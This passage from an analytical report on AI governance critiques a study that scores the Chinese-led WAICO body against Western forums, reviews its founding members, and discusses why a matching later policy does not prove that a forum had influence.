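The council's funding has weaker safeguards than that of the UN panel and Dialogue. According to Sytnik, the council can accept donations from states, companies and individuals, but the agreement does not limit one donor's share, require a public register of donations or set out a separate procedure for conflicts of interest. The UN resolution requires the panel and the Dialogue to publish contributions.

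A formalisation score does not reflect any of this, because a budget earns the same point whether it is well or poorly guarded. The score also omits two other gaps that Sytnik points out. WAICO plans to help align technical standards but will have no permanent, independent body of scientific experts, and members must settle disputes by consultation because the treaty has no binding arbitration. For AI safety, the lack of experts may matter more than any of the five elements in the score, because an organisation that wants its members to accept a common test for dangerous models needs people who can judge whether the test works.

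### Weaknesses in the method

The index subtracts safety from development, which treats the two as a trade-off, but a country can want both cheap access to AI and strict tests of it. An organisation that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, the same as one that gave full weight to openness and none to the other four. If WAICO began to give more weight to safety, its score would move towards those of the Western bodies even if it did just as much for development as before.

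This is a particular problem for Chinese texts, which treat development and *anquan* as equal goals. WAICO's +2.0 could describe an organisation with full marks for sovereignty, development and openness and one point for safety, or a very different one with two points for those principles and none for safety. Showing development and safety on separate axes would avoid the problem, and others could do this because the researchers have released their data.

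The empty space around WAICO also depends on a half-point difference between two scores. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to all states and strongly emphasises development, scores +1.0, and Guey and colleagues describe it as close to the centre. China's Initiative scores +1.5 and counts as WAICO's neighbour. Half a point is the smallest possible difference in the score for one principle, so another coder could have put the two in the same place. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree.

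Fifteen cases is a small sample, given that an earlier study coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey and colleagues chose prominent examples from each group of countries, and they discuss the most obvious omission, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with universal membership that works to close the digital divide. They argue that the ITU is a technical agency and not a general organisation for AI governance. That argument is weaker now that the treaty exists, because WAICO's reported work on standards, training and joint projects looks much like a technical agency's.

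The cases also differ in kind. The EU AI Act gets the top score for formalisation, but it is a law, and the researchers had to count its enforcement apparatus as if it were an organisation. Their rules for breadth define the two ends of the scale but give no formula for the values between them, so it is hard to say why Bletchley scores 0.60 and Seoul 0.55.

WAICO was the hardest case to code. Guey and colleagues could read the Council of Europe's convention as a negotiated legal text, but for WAICO they cite a government news report about Li Qiang's 2025 speech. Proposals tend to be broad and welcoming because nobody has yet argued over the details. The researchers acknowledge this problem and try to limit its effect by scoring purpose and institutional machinery separately. Even so, the formalisation score was out of date within weeks, and the orientation score needs to be reassessed against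 the treaty, whose aims include safety as well as a smaller digital divide.

### The study's expectations and the actual members

Guey and colleagues also recorded three expectations that others could check later. This was good practice because, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, no country had formally announced its membership before the July signing.

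WAICO was expected to attract mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and it broadly has. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was citing 38 founding states, and none of the 37 whose names are known is in the G7 or the EU. Some members have links to both sides, however. Kenya belongs to the network of government testing institutes, and Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

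They also correctly predicted that the treaty would set no political or values-based condition for joining. Membership is open to every state. China had promised this from the start, so the prediction was easy to make.

The third expectation was that few signatories would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, whose founding members described themselves as sharing democratic values. At least three of the 37 signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, had joined that partnership by 2022, which is still a small overlap. This adds little to the first result, because a group of mostly developing countries was always likely to share few members with a partnership of mostly rich ones.

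All three expectations therefore hold, but they would also hold if WAICO became only a training programme. Governments may have signed to get the courses and computing power, without wanting to form a centre of power in world politics. A better test would be whether the members take common positions elsewhere, for example in the UN consultations of 2027.

The early signs on that are mixed. Sytnik counts only seven of the eleven BRICS members among the signatories. In September the BRICS leaders welcomed the Shanghai conference in their Delhi declaration but did not mention WAICO, even though the study had classified the BRICS statement on AI as having the same orientation as WAICO. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering an invitation.

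Kazakhstan does not fit easily into any theory of two poles, because it joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO treaty in July. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that Pax Silica members may lose their place if they also join the competing Chinese system. If the United States carried out the warning, WAICO's members would face a political condition after all, imposed by Washington.

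### Why a matching policy does not prove influence

A forum reaches the grade of documented change only if there is evidence that it affected what someone did. A later policy that resembles the forum's text is not enough, because the two can agree for other reasons.

The scientists' London Declaration and the chair's statement at WAIC 2026 both express concern about attacks on critical infrastructure. The officials may have listened to the scientists, but the two documents may both be responses to the same event. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed governments by then, and it could have prompted the Chinese warning without the declaration.

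The order of publication can also mislead. Governments often prepare a policy for months before announcing it at a conference, so a text published later may have been written first. A government may join a forum because it already plans to do what the forum recommends. For the same reason, the count of twelve safety frameworks, the summits' best result, overstates what Seoul achieved. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul promise, and companies that already meant to write one had less reason to refuse to sign.

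Vague texts make the problem worse, because almost any policy agrees with them. If a forum calls for safe and controllable AI, nearly every later regulation will look like a success. A match in an unusual detail would be much better evidence. If China's standards committee TC260 adopted the same yellow lines as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with the same test scores, few people would think it was a coincidence.

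Officials sometimes name the initiative behind a policy. TC260, for example, wrote that its 2024 safety framework was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. This is some evidence that the initiative led to the framework, but Chinese agencies routinely cite the leadership's programmes, and TC260 might have written much the same framework without it.

Comparing Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments with those that did not is more informative than the worldwide total. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never signed. Signing seems to have made little difference to Chinese developers over that period.

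These tests favour public forums over private ones. Companies publish their frameworks, but a remark in a closed workshop may change an official's mind without leaving any record. The China-US incident channel would be the hardest to judge, because if a message through it persuaded Beijing or Washington not to retaliate for an accident, both governments would have good reasons to keep it secret.
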